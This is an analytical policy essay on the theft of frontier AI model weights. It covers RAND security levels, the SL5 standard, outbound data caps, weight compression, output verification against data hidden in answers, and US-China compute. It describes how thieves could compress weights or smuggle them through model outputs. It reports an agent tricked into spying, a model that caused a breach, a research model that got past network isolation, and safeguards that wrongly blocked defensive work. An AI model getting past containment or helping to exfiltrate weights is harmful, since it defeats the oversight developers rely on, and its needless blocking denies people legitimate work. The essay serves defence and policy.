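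The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French developer Mistral in 2024.

No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have become public since December 2025, but in May 2026 hackers stole source code from Mistral and threatened to publish it. Mistral confirmed a breach but said it had not affected core systems or user data, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents.

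Another group used Anthropic's Mythos while the company was restricting access to it, but did not get a copy of its weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group had learned useful information from an earlier hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The hackers who broke into Mercor allegedly took about four terabytes of data, twice the size of the example trillion-weight model described earlier. If that figure is right, the size of a weights file would not be enough to protect it from criminals who had broken into a poorly defended company.

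### Why the lack of known thefts is weak evidence

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never find out that someone has stolen its weights. A developer that does find out has reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could alarm customers and investors and reveal to the thief what the defenders know. A state that has stolen weights will usually want to hide the theft to keep its access and avoid retaliation. According to RAND, most of the advanced groups behind such attacks go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed also said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

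The formula for undetected theft in the previous section can show why this silence is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. The public learns of a theft only if the victim detects it and somebody discloses it. Suppose victims detect half of all thefts by states and 40 per cent of the detected thefts become public. The public then hears about one theft in five. Someone who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a state had already stolen frontier weights should lower that estimate only to 44 per cent after hearing of no cases.

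The lack of public reports of weight theft is better evidence about criminals, who often sell what they steal or demand money not to publish it, as Mistral's attackers did. If four in five criminal thefts became public, the same 50 per cent estimate would fall to 17 per cent. The fairly steady gap between American and Chinese models is also mild evidence that China has not openly exploited stolen weights.

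### What security professionals expect

Dean reports "strong consensus" in anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. Dean takes this as a sign that current security is far from able to stop a state.

This was an informal poll, and people who attend workshops on AI security may well be more worried about it than other security professionals. They may also have influenced one another. Dean published the results in April 2025, so the answers don't reflect later changes in security or in AI's hacking ability.

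Even if the consensus is right that a theft is likely, the yearly risk could vary widely. April 2025 to the end of 2029 is about 4.7 years. If the chance of a theft over that time is *P* and the risk is the same every year, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/4.7)

A 60 per cent chance over the whole period equals about 18 per cent a year, and a 90 per cent chance about 39 per cent. For the nine-month lead in the worked example, these risks would give discounts of 11 and 24 per cent. The question covered any frontier American model, so the risk to a particular company would be lower.

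### How AI changes attack and defence

AI is already helping attackers. In November 2025, Anthropic revealed that state-backed hackers had tricked its coding agent into carrying out a spying campaign against about 30 organisations (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). In July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

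Criminals are using AI agents too. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers sent it instructions for an agent that hijacks other people's models and uses them to plan and run further attacks. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), Symantec's researchers found nothing new in the individual techniques but said combining them in one agent lowers the skill an operator needs. The attackers wanted databases, passwords and cryptocurrency, so this is evidence about hacking in general rather than weight theft.

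Tests also suggest that frontier models are getting better at hacking. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress in June 2026 that AI agents can now carry out complex cyber tasks by themselves, including finding previously unknown vulnerabilities. Its testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, cites work by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The Forum describes the improvement as the continuation of a long-term trend, not a sudden jump. If so, developers can anticipate some of the increase in risk and prepare for it.

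AI may strengthen the weaker attackers most. A later essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), which shares authors with the RAND report, warns that AI models will increasingly empower adversaries with fewer resources. Of the 11 methods that RAND estimates become likely to work between OC2 and OC3, eight involve software, credentials or suppliers, and an AI agent could plausibly help with most of them. The other three are bribery, extortion and planting a device, which still depend largely on people. AI would be less useful for raising an operation from OC4 to OC5, because more of that difference comes from spies and physical access.

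Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Axios reported that OpenAI made this argument after the Hugging Face breach and added that AI can show how several flaws combine into one attack. In a survey described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 78 per cent of the national security professionals surveyed considered cybersecurity a top area of promise for AI in defence.

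The benefit depends on how quickly defenders act. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on organisations to patch the most important flaws that frontier models reveal and to strengthen their defences, ideally within a few months. Frontier developers have an advantage because they can search their own systems for flaws with a new model before outsiders can use it. Other defenders may struggle to get suitable tools. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated its breach, safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

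If AI helps developers fix most of their software flaws before attackers can exploit them, it could lower the overall chance of theft. More of the remaining risk would then come from insiders and physical access, which states are best equipped to exploit.

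## Security levels, outbound data limits and where the laboratories stand

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match its five classes of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as rough benchmarks based on expert opinion and warns that they are not a complete compliance standard.

### The five levels

| Level | Meant to withstand | Measures that mark the step up |
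|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Access controls on sensitive files, multifactor authentication, regular software updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Most professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption whenever they move; monitoring of copies; reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access for few people, and only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive actions; a programme to catch insiders; two independent layers of defence |
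| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading states (OC4) | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights even during use; integrity tests for some staff; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters; equipment and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers; eight independent layers |

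To get from SL1 to SL2, a company mostly has to apply ordinary security measures well on every system, because one neglected server can be enough for an attacker. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

At SL3, the company has to assume that the attacker already has some access or knows about an unfixed flaw. The main response is to shrink the attack surface, the places where someone could try to get in. Staff can still use the model, but only through a narrow software interface that answers their requests without letting them copy the model's weights.

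The step to SL4 is harder because the company has to stop trusting software at the most critical points. An attacker who has taken over a computer can change a software setting that limits outgoing data, but cannot remotely change the capacity of a slow cable. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

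For SL1 to SL4, RAND describes a system that can "likely" thwart the attackers matched to that level. For SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system does so. When RAND published the levels in 2024, it considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The experts also disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. A company could therefore adopt every SL4 measure and still not know how likely it is to lose its weights to a state. Dean's definition specifies the result instead, requiring a 95 per cent chance of success, but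 a company cannot work out that chance from a checklist of measures.

### The SL5 standard of 2026

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. About 100 engineers and specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators work on its technical side. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips.

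Under the standard, the weights stay in a weight enclave, a set of computers in a single building used only for work that needs direct access to the weights, such as training and running the model. A larger research network surrounds the enclave and can cover several sites. Neither is connected to the internet. Researchers can try out new code on the larger network, but the enclave runs only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed.

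An ordinary commercial data centre has guards, locked doors and access logs. An SL5 site would also need:

- rooms built to the rules for handling secret American intelligence, with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, no windows unless a safety code demands them, and shielding that keeps radio signals in
- a conditioned power supply, because an eavesdropper can learn about a computer's work from changes in the power it draws
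- a ban on wireless devices, cameras and microphones
- interlocking double doors at every entrance, and at least two people with the highest clearance present at all times, with an escort for everybody else
- a physical cap on the data leaving the enclave, so that anything larger has to go out on encrypted drives
- AI chips that keep the weights secret even from the computer that hosts them, encrypt what they send to one another, and detect tampering.

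The chips may be the hardest part, since none on sale meet all these requirements. According to the standard, the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's main processor, and commercial designs do not cover physical attacks on the chip. Security features take years to develop, so AI companies would have to persuade chip makers to include them long before the companies need them. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, still treats hardware-enforced protection for weights as a subject for research.

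Staff are also a security risk. The standard sorts employees into five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring for those with the most access to the weights. It describes this as the best approximation of government clearance available to a private company, but leaves open whether it would be good enough. Using the government's own system may not be practical. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, task force co-lead Thiergart (2025) said that American clearance processes are too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens.

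The draft also leaves open whether a developer could train one model across several sites. It prohibits direct network links between weight enclaves in different buildings and requires large transfers between them to travel on physical drives. It gives a speculative example in which sites exchange training updates by drive once a day.

Nobody yet knows how to serve a model to the public from inside such a facility. Thiergart lists this as an unsolved problem, and RAND said in 2024 that it would need more research. The standard is mainly meant for a developer that is close to automating AI research, when using a model internally may be worth more than selling access to it. SL5 would therefore protect unreleased models best, since the developer would have to copy a model to less secure servers to release it.

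That would still preserve part of the lead. In the worked example earlier, a thief took a month-old model from a leader nine months ahead and cut the lead to 3.4 months. If the leader had kept the model in an SL5 facility for four months before releasing it, and the thief could reach only the released copy, *G* would be five months instead of two, and the lead after the theft would be 5.8 months.

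### Where the laboratories stand

Companies rarely say which security level they have reached, so most public estimates come from people who work with them. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and that some laboratories were at a much lower level. She stressed that this was her own estimate and was not based on public statements.

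Even that may have been too high. In the same talk, she said that some researchers still had weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though she expected companies to phase this out. RAND's benchmark for SL2 requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so any laboratory that let researchers keep them on their own hardware had not fully met SL2.

The estimate is about a year and a half old. If it was roughly right, a typical frontier laboratory in mid-2025 might have stopped a criminal gang but probably not a standard operation by a leading state.

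Companies make most of their security promises in voluntary safety frameworks, which require stronger protection for more dangerous models. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended RAND levels for particular capabilities, up to about SL4 for models that could largely automate AI research. Anthropic promised to protect its most capable models from criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not from states that target the company specifically or insiders with privileged access to the systems that process weights. OpenAI listed types of control, such as access management and audits, without matching them to RAND's levels.

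The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers commit to protecting their weights from cybercrime groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. A commitment to stop criminals does not cover states with the chips to use a stolen model, which are the attackers most likely to end a national lead.

Anthropic has given the most detailed recent account of its own security. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and better align the model with human values, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory in January.

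Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, and Daily Sabah both say it was training. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the model's release and limits on its use by employees. Amodei's essay also mentions earlier delays to release and to employee use, which may explain the difference. The difference matters for theft because a delay to training would let Anthropic finish its new defences before the model has any weights to steal.

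Anthropic has also created tightly restricted computer clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company plans to move more of its research into similar environments and is replacing some outside software with its own. It has moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

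The last number is hard to interpret because it is evidence both that Anthropic searched hard and that its systems had contained a great many flaws. If the search caught 95 per cent of them, about 950 would remain. Most would probably be minor, but an attacker may need only a few. Amodei said AI-driven searches are typically finding flaws on this scale across the industry, so companies that have searched less thoroughly probably still have many.

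OpenAI announced new measures on 18 November 2026, including a requirement to isolate frontier training from the internet. It also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model got past its network isolation, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). OpenAI was worried about what the model might do, but isolation that fails to contain a model may also fail to stop a thief from sending weights out. Isolation is one of the measures RAND expects at SL4 and SL5, the highest levels, and a company must have the others in place too to reach either level.

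All of these are the companies' own accounts, and there is much less independent evidence. Anthropic has given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". METR and SecureBio specialise in testing what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, which is a different skill from testing whether a spy could copy the weights. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes deliberate attempts to steal the company's own weights. Published results from such attempts by an outside team would be much better evidence than a list of new measures.

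Evidence from outside the laboratories is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that police arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 for allegedly hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors also described photographs that appeared to show reconnaissance of other rooms. The allegation is unproven, and a recorder can capture secrets but not weights. Still, the case suggests that someone already inside the building could get into sensitive rooms.

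The evidence suggests that the best-defended laboratories are between SL3 and SL4 at the end of 2026, with a few measures from SL5. This judgement is based mainly on an old estimate and the companies' own claims. No laboratory is likely to be at SL5, because the standard for it is a first draft and suitable chips do not exist.

### The least secure holder

A country's lead depends on every organisation that holds weights near the frontier. Suppose three American companies have such models, and their chances of losing them to China in the coming year are 5, 10 and 40 per cent. If the risks are independent, the chance that China gets at least one model is

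1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60) = 49%

Halving the most secure company's risk to 2.5 per cent lowers the national risk only to 47 per cent, while halving the least secure company's risk to 20 per cent lowers it to 32 per cent. Improving the least secure company may also be cheaper, because it can still adopt measures from the lower security levels, while the most secure company has to work on the expensive ones.

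Real attackers would make this worse because they can choose their targets. The calculation treats the three risks as fixed, but a state that finds one company too hard to steal from can send the same people to another.

The least secure company may have an older model, which limits the damage from a theft. If that company is two months behind the leader, *G* in the worked example rises from two months to four, and a theft leaves a lead of five months instead of 3.4. China would still have cut the nine-month lead by four months without stealing anything from the leading company.

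A single company can have the same problem with its own copies. Developers run their models in cloud companies' data centres, and some customers run models on their own premises, which RAND counts as a separate environment to protect. If a developer at SL4 puts its weights in a partner's SL2 data centre, a thief has to defeat only SL2. Cloud companies are targets too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an infiltration of the email systems of Microsoft, a large cloud host, among the breaches at leading AI companies.

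Insiders at the company hosting the weights add a further risk. A senior executive at a cloud company might be able to arrange access to machines that almost nobody at the AI developer can enter. A developer's promise to resist insiders doesn't cover that executive if it counts only the developer's own employees as insiders. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly addressed this by requiring the company to document how its models would meet the security standard even in a partner's environment. But documentation is a weak defence unless the developer can inspect the partner's site or encrypt the weights so that the host cannot read them. Confidential computing would allow such encryption, which is one reason RAND's experts valued it highly.

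Companies have too little reason to solve this by themselves. Each one pays for its own security, but if its weights reach a foreign state, the whole country loses part of its lead. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework noted that one company's precautions are worth much less to society unless the rest of the field takes them too. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private business decisions. A common minimum standard would help most at the companies with the weakest security, where the example above suggests most of the national risk lies.

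### Limiting how fast data can leave

Model weights are large, which gives defenders a physical advantage. An engineer can remember the idea behind a new training method, and Thiergart points out that a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code, but nobody can memorise several terabytes of numbers. A thief working over a network has to send the whole file out of the data centre, and the developer can limit how fast any data leaves.

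The AI 2027 scenario shows how this could work. After China steals a model from the fictional company OpenBrain, the company closes many of the high-speed connections out of its data centres. Its next model takes up about 10 terabytes, and the company wants any theft over the network to take at least 90 days. There are about 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so the limit is

10 trillion bytes ÷ 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.3 megabytes a second

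A home internet connection can often upload that fast. The limit still allows about 200,000 words of plain text a second, so a model that only writes text could do a lot of work under it. Images, audio and video need far more bandwidth.

An outbound data limit works even if the developer hasn't noticed the thief, so the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* relies on it as a hard cap in case monitoring fails. The standard calls for each developer to set the limit according to the size of its model, and says the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to be sent out. To stay under the cap, a developer can process results inside the enclave and send out only summaries, or remove the model's long working notes from its answers.

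RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Who is right depends partly on what the data centre does. Strict limits are much easier to apply to internal models than to public ones, because companies serving the public often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and a limit of 1.3 megabytes a second allows only about 111. At 300 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use the entire flow would have the 10-terabyte file in just over a month.

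The limit also has to apply to all sites combined. If ten data centres hold the same model and each can send out 1.3 megabytes a second, a thief with access to all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in nine days. An outbound limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a few portable drives, so the SL5 standard combines it with escorts, double doors and a rule that two people must always be present.

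### Compression

A thief can get around part of the limit by making the file smaller first:

time to steal = file size ÷ (compression × outbound limit)

With tenfold compression, the 10-terabyte file shrinks to one terabyte and can be sent out in nine days instead of 90. To make the transfer take 90 days again, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 0.13 megabytes a second.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could shrink weights by 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. Developers usually compress models much less because they want to run the compressed version efficiently. A thief only has to restore the model later, and can spend more time and computing power doing it.

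A faster theft also gives the defender fewer chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has the same chance of detecting the thief each day. If that chance is *q* and the theft takes *T* days, the thief escapes notice with probability (1 − *q*)^*T*. For the AI 2027 file and limit, this gives:

| Compression | Time to steal | Chance of escaping notice if *q* = 1% | If *q* = 5% |
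|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 40% | 1% |
| 10 times | 9 days | 91% | 63% |
| 16 times | 5.6 days | 95% | 75% |
| 100 times | 22 hours | 99% | 95% |

A developer with a 5 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day would almost certainly catch a thief who copied the weights uncompressed, but almost certainly wouldn't catch one who first compressed them by a factor of 100.

The real effect may be smaller. The clearest result, 16-fold compression, comes from a model with only 1.5 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model has. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models are easier to compress, but they judged the larger models by how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not by how well the models performed. Some of the saving may also have been made already, because developers commonly run models compressed two to four times. A file already compressed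 fourfold would need to shrink only fourfold again to reach 16 times. The 10 terabytes in AI 2027 is the size at full precision, before any such compression.

A developer that sets its outbound data limit by the uncompressed size of its model probably overestimates how long a theft would take. The developer would be safer assuming at least tenfold compression and checking whether the business can operate under the lower limit.

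Of the defences they tested, Brown and colleagues prefer a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that lets the owner prove that a file is a copy. The watermark is cheap and fairly hard to remove, but it cannot stop a theft. It helps detect one only if the owner can examine the suspect weights, which a state using a stolen model in secret would never allow. It would be more useful against a thief who publishes or sells the file.

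### Checking the model's outputs

A company that sells access to a model has to let a lot of data out, and a thief who controls its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which has a co-author at Anthropic, proposes a way to detect this.

The method relies on a model's answers being largely reproducible. A model picks each word partly at random, but the computer generates that randomness from a starting number, so a second computer with the same model, question and starting number should produce nearly the same answer. The developer keeps a separate, trusted server that checks answers by recomputing them before they leave the data centre. Small differences are normal because chips do not always round numbers the same way. A thief who changes words to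 carry hidden data causes differences that are harder to explain, so the thief has to hide very little or risk discovery.

In tests on an open model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic, with a false alarm rate below 1 per cent. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a thief stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. If the thief could use all of that traffic, the theft would take about a day without the check and more than 200 days with it. By then, the stolen model might be too old to be worth much.

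Compression would undo much of this gain. If the thief could shrink the one-terabyte file by a factor of 16, the theft would take about 12 and a half days instead of 200. With a factor of 100, it would take two days. This assumes that both results carry over to frontier models and that their effects multiply, which nobody has tested. But the calculation shows that a 200-fold slowdown gives less protection than it seems to, and that developers would still need to limit total outgoing data.

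The check is useless if the thief also controls the checking server or can send data out by a route that avoids it. It also doesn't detect a model revealing its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, since the trusted copy would give the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues see the method as a way to move from SL3 to SL4 and as a basis for SL5. It is also useful to companies that don't expect spies, because it detects bugs that make a model give wrong answers.

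### Why smaller models weaken these limits

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on AI 2027 before its release, proposed limiting uploads from AI servers. He has since become less optimistic about such limits, partly because he now thinks thieves could compress models further than he had assumed, and partly because of a trend towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems.

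A smaller model takes less time to steal at any given limit. The developer would need the same limit of 0.13 megabytes a second to make the theft of an uncompressed one-terabyte model last 90 days. With tenfold compression, the theft would take nine days.

Reinforcement learning could also reduce the amount of data a thief needs to steal. If most of a model's value comes from that stage, a thief might be able to transfer much of what the model learned there into a different model without the original file. Greenblatt is unsure how much of future models' value will come from reinforcement learning rather than from the earlier training that makes them large. If most of it comes from the earlier training, the models' size will remain a good defence.

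In AI 2027, limits on outbound data help protect OpenBrain's two later models until the company reaches SL5 in December 2027. Greenblatt finds that date vaguely plausible, but he guesses that China would steal from the company again before then, taking the results of the later training and probably a full set of weights.

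## What a rival can do with stolen weights

A thief who has the weights still has to load them onto suitable chips, set up software to run the model and connect it to tools. To stay near the frontier, the thief also has to keep training the model. China has engineers who can do all of this, so its use of a stolen American model would depend mainly on how many chips it could spare.

### What the thief must supply

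Fewer than a hundred chips can hold even a very large model. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, has 128 gigabytes of memory. The trillion-weight model from the earlier example takes up two terabytes, so 16 of these chips could hold it. A 10-terabyte model would need 79. Both models would need a few more chips for working data.

Running the model for a whole company or country takes far more chips, and their speed matters too. A chip has to read the weights from its memory again for each word it writes. Huawei's newer 950DT reads four terabytes a second, half as much as Nvidia's B300. The B300 calculates almost seven times as fast, so Chinese chips are less of a handicap for running a finished model than for training one. But the fast memory they need is scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, only about 320,000 of them 950DTs.

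The thief also needs software that combines the weights in the right order. Engineers can work out much of a model's structure from the weight file, and a spy who can copy terabytes of weights can probably copy the developer's code too. But that code would be written for American chips, and adapting it to Huawei's could be slow. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, and gives this as one reason Chinese companies train overwhelmingly on American chips.

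A thief with smuggled Nvidia chips could skip most of this work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Rented chips would be less useful, because many are in foreign data centres where the owner or an intelligence agency might discover the stolen model. They could still free up chips in China by taking over ordinary work.

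To act as an agent, a model needs programs that let it search, run code and divide up tasks. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future coding system in which about eight copies of a model work together. The instructions for organising those copies would not be in the weights file. Chinese companies already build such systems around their own models and could use the stolen model in them instead, though it might work less well with unfamiliar tools.

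The thief may want to train the model further, to remove its refusals, teach it new tasks or use it as the starting point for a better model. This takes more skill than running the model, but China is well placed to do it. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers did their undergraduate degrees there, and more and more of them are staying.

### What comes free with the file

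A rival that steals the weights mainly benefits by getting the finished model's abilities without the cost of developing it. It can also run the model without the developer's monitoring, usage limits or account bans.

The file also contains clues about the model's design, such as its size and how it divides work among its parts. Engineers can see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, and they can train their own models better with these probabilities than with written answers alone.

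Stolen weights don't include the training data, the tasks and rewards used in later training, or the records of what the developer tried and abandoned. A thief with only the weights could therefore match the leader's current model and still struggle to build the next one. China might already have some of this knowledge. In AI 2027, its spies steal algorithmic secrets all the time, but they steal the weights only once because those are much harder to get.

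### Comparing American and Chinese compute

In its policy paper, Anthropic reports that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives the same figures. McGuire multiplied the performance of the chips each company had announced by the number it might make. The figures Anthropic reports match his deliberately generous case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the percentages fall to under 3 in 2026 and 1 in 2027. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, used the figures more favourable to China.

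Epoch AI reaches nearly the same result for 2026 by estimating how much memory Huawei can obtain. It expects Huawei's chips to provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Anthropic also cites a forecast, attributed only to "one study", that the United States would have an elevenfold advantage if it tightened its restrictions. 80,000 Hours reports that the present advantage is sixteenfold, but names no source.

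Other estimates go as low as threefold. They include figures from the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, and from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2027 | 50 to 100 times |
| 80,000 Hours | Computing power each country makes | About 50 times |
| IFP | New compute in 2026, without American exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
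| Epoch AI | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | About 25 times |
| 80,000 Hours | Computing power each country has | About 16 times |
| Anthropic | Forecast with tighter restrictions | About 11 times |
| Epoch AI | Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | About 7 times |
| AI Futures Project | Shares of world compute | About 5 times |
| IFP | New compute in 2026, with unlimited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
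| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025 | About 3 times |

The largest ratios compare what each side makes, and China makes much less than it uses. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. CSIS gets the smallest ratio because it counts chips regardless of how powerful they are, and it notes that the gap in computing power is larger.

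IFP's ratio for the American advantage ranges from 21 to 49, depending on how widely American companies use a feature of Nvidia's newest chips that speeds up work by storing numbers with less precision. Policy could change the ratio even more. The United States approved sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it, so the unlimited sales in IFP's other scenario have not happened.

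Rented compute is the biggest unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates a world total of about 20 million, and China's 10 per cent share would be about two million. Renting nine million more would give Chinese companies 11 of the world's 20 million, which is hard to believe. But renting even one million would increase their compute by half. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for the Chinese AI industry's services to estimate that the industry must be using at least about 560,000 H100-equivalents, including a training cluster.

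Counting only chips that are physically in China, which is the most useful comparison for a thief, the country is at a disadvantage of about seven to one. A single Chinese laboratory is probably further behind, because the chips are spread among many companies that also need them for other work, such as recommending videos. Large training runs also work best with many chips in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

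### How many copies each side could run

In AI 2027, the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has about four million H100-equivalents and uses 6 per cent of them to run 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. That works out to about 1.2 H100-equivalents per copy, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a human.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or two to three million H100-equivalents. The table below assumes 2.5 million for a leading American developer and a sixteenth of that for a Chinese one. It also shows what China could do if its government pooled half of the country's two million H100-equivalents, roughly as it does in the AI 2027 scenario.

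| Who runs the model | H100-equivalents | Copies using 6% of them | Copies using 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American developer | 2,500,000 | 125,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Chinese developer | 156,000 | 7,800 | 65,000 |
| Chinese national project | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 417,000 |

A Chinese developer that gave half its chips to the stolen model could run about half as many copies as an American developer using 6 per cent of its own chips. It would then have much less compute for training and for its customers. The Chinese figures are also somewhat too high, because H100-equivalents measure chips' rated performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the Ascend 910C performs only 60 per cent as well as an H100.

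Even 7,800 copies would be a large workforce. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat 200,000 copies as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, so 7,800 would equal about 2,000 such coders. That may be enough for hacking. In their scenario, American officials see a critical advantage in an earlier model, Agent-2, because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. A chip shortage would be a more serious problem if a company like ByteDance wanted to offer a large stolen model to all of its chatbot's roughly 380 million monthly users.

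### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief improves it, while the leader goes on training new ones. Its advantage over the thief's own models lasts only until those models reach the same level. In the terms of the formula for the effective lead, where *L* is the nominal lead and *G* is the gap once the stolen model is in use,

useful life = *L* − *G*

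If the lead is nine months and *G* is two months, the thief has seven months in which the stolen model is better than anything it could have built itself. With a four-month lead, it has two months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, so the value of a theft could vary a great deal with its timing.

Suppose the thief runs the stolen model but learns nothing from it. In the nine-month example, the lead falls to two months when the model starts working, one month after the theft. It then grows by a month every month until it is back to nine. Over the year after the theft, the lead averages about seven months, about two months less than it would have without the theft. If the thief could copy each new version as the leader produced it, the average would be 2.6 months, a reduction of more than six months.

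Free models also catch up with stolen ones. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. A thief who took a newly released model would therefore have about four months before rivals could get something similar for free. This period may be shrinking. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, finds that in each generation, open models have taken half as long to match the first closed model as in the previous generation.

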